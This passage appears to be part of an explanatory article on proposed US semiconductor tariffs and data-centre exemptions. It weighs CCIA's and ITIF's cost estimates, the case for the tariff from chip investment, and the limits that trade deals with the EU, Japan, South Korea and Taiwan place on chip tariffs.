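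Lutnick called the policy "targeted", while Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes a broad tariff that would exempt companies committed to US manufacturing. Both descriptions could be right if the tariff covered many products but few companies had to pay it. Lutnick did not announce a rate, a start date or a list of products, and his remarks quoted in The Korea Times do not make clear what would happen to data centres.

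### What would it cost to tax data centres?

The most widely quoted estimate is that applying semiconductor tariffs to data centres would cost the US about $90 billion a year and put 243,000 jobs at risk. It comes from *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), which the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) published on 11 June and its chief economist wrote. CCIA is a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which build many of the data centres concerned and would pay much of the tariff.

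The calculation starts with the effect of a 25% tariff on the cost of a data centre. As Stan explains, CCIA takes computing equipment to be 78% of the cost, and assumes that operators import 80% of that equipment:

78% × 80% × 25% = 15.6%

A $10 billion data centre would thus cost about $1.56 billion more. CCIA estimates that this increase would cause companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about 20% of the construction planned for 2026 to 2030. It values the lost construction at $450 billion, or $90 billion a year (about 0.29% of GDP).

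Those numbers are for a tariff on all imported computing equipment in data centres. So the study is a reasonable guide to the cost of something like the August plan without any offsets, but it greatly overstates the cost of just dropping the exemption from the existing tariff.

The 20% is also uncertain. It implies that construction falls by about 1.3% for every 1% increase in cost. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, uses a similar price sensitivity for information technology in general, taken from earlier research. But companies racing to build AI data centres may care less about price than ordinary computer buyers. Prices of random-access memory rose by 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to ITIF's *Section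 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026), and Nvidia's data-centre revenue kept growing afterwards.

CCIA also seems to treat each dollar of lost construction as a dollar of lost GDP. This overstates the direct effect, because GDP excludes imports and, on the study's assumptions, imported equipment makes up 62% of a data centre's cost. Losing $90 billion of construction would directly reduce GDP by about $34 billion. Data centres that were only delayed would still add to GDP later. The government would also collect duty on equipment imported for the 80% of construction that went ahead, roughly $56 billion a year on these figures, which would be a cost to the operators but not to the country as a whole.

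Other losses could push the total back up, since businesses with less computing power may become less productive. ITIF tried to account for this in *US Semiconductor Tariffs Could Reduce GDP Growth by $1.4 Trillion* (2025), which models a 25% tariff on semiconductors and estimates a cumulative loss of $4,208 per American household over ten years. In that model, the tariff raises $21 billion, while slower growth reduces other tax revenue by nearly $186 billion.

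Revenue of $21 billion over ten years at a 25% rate implies taxed imports of only about $8.4 billion a year. Americans imported 17 times that value of processing units in the first half of 2026 alone. The ITIF and CCIA models therefore appear to assume tariffs on very different sets of goods, so one should not be read as confirming the other's total. Both still give good reason to expect that a broad tariff would cost more than it raised, or at least that its revenue would be a poor argument for it.

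### The case for making data centres pay

The administration's main argument is that tariffs bring chip production to the United States. Data centres are among the largest buyers of advanced chips. If they can import everything duty-free, a tariff gives their suppliers little reason to move production.

That is a better argument for phase two than for the January tariff. It would also reverse the reasoning behind the exemption, though Trump could still cite Lutnick's broader finding that the country depends too heavily on foreign chips.

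Supporters can point to TSMC, which announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona on 4 December, when Trump visited its site in Phoenix (Stimson, 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*). Its previous commitment was $265 billion (Cirrone, 2026, *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion*). If the threat of tariffs helped bring this about, it did so before phase two existed and while data centres were still exempt. The administration may therefore get much of what it wants by continuing to threaten the tariff.

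Another possible cause is the 35% tax credit that the United States offers for investment in chip plants, which is available only if construction starts by 31 December 2026 (박, 2026, *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*). The credit could explain a groundbreaking four weeks before that deadline even without a tariff. John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced a bill on 19 November to extend the credit for five years. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, wants both tariffs and the credit, arguing that tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States and that the credit makes building affordable.

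New plants also take years to build. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, broke ground in August on a $4 billion site in Indiana and plans to start mass production there in the second half of 2029. Trump's term ends earlier, in January 2029. Until such plants open, most buyers would have to pay the tariff or go without, because the United States makes only 12% of the world's chips, according to ITIF. In *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, Chinese analysts said that tariffs alone were unlikely to reshape such a global industry. China has an interest in that conclusion, but the Indiana timetable supports it.

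American export controls, which are separate from the tariffs, can work against the same goal. SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm scrapped plans for two memory plants in New York State worth about $45 billion, almost half as much as TSMC's new commitment. Lee reported that the group had wanted to expand its factory in Dalian, China, to help pay for the plants, but Washington had not granted the export licences it needed for the equipment.

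### Which trade deals limit chip tariffs?

Several governments obtained promises about semiconductor tariffs before phase two took shape. The table lists the main terms they and the United States announced.

| Partner | Announced | Promise on Section 232 chip tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2025 | No more than 15%, including the ordinary duty |
| Japan | September 2025 | A rate no higher than any other country's |
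| South Korea | November 2025 | Terms no worse than in a later deal covering at least as much chip trade |
| Taiwan | January 2026 | Duty-free allowances tied to US plants, and a reduced rate above them |

Of these four, only the EU has a fixed tariff ceiling, at 15%. Japan's promise should bring it the same rate as long as the EU's ceiling holds. South Korea's promise depends on a comparison with another country, most obviously Taiwan. Terms like Taiwan's would give Samsung and SK hynix allowances only in proportion to what they build.

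The January proclamation has no lower rate for any of these partners, so the promises would be tested only in phase two. They would give American data centres uneven protection. The EU's ceiling applies to European goods, but most AI servers come from Taiwan and Mexico. Buyers of those servers would depend on TSMC's allowance or on whatever terms Mexico could negotiate.

### The position in December 2026

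Trump does not appear to have issued a phase-two proclamation by 6 December. After the ceremony in Arizona, he warned that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. Lee reports neither a date for any such tariff nor a decision about data centres.

A separate investigation under Section 301 has added to the confusion. On 3 December the Trade Representative published a finding that South Korea has too much manufacturing capacity, and proposed duties of up to 25% on Korean products. The finding singled out memory chips, and Lee treats it as further pressure on Samsung and SK hynix. But the proposed duties exclude semiconductors because Section 232 covers them, as 안 (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper ETNews on 26 November. A Korean memory chip bound for an American data centre would therefore avoid the Section 301 duty, and for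 now it is not taxed under Section 232 either.
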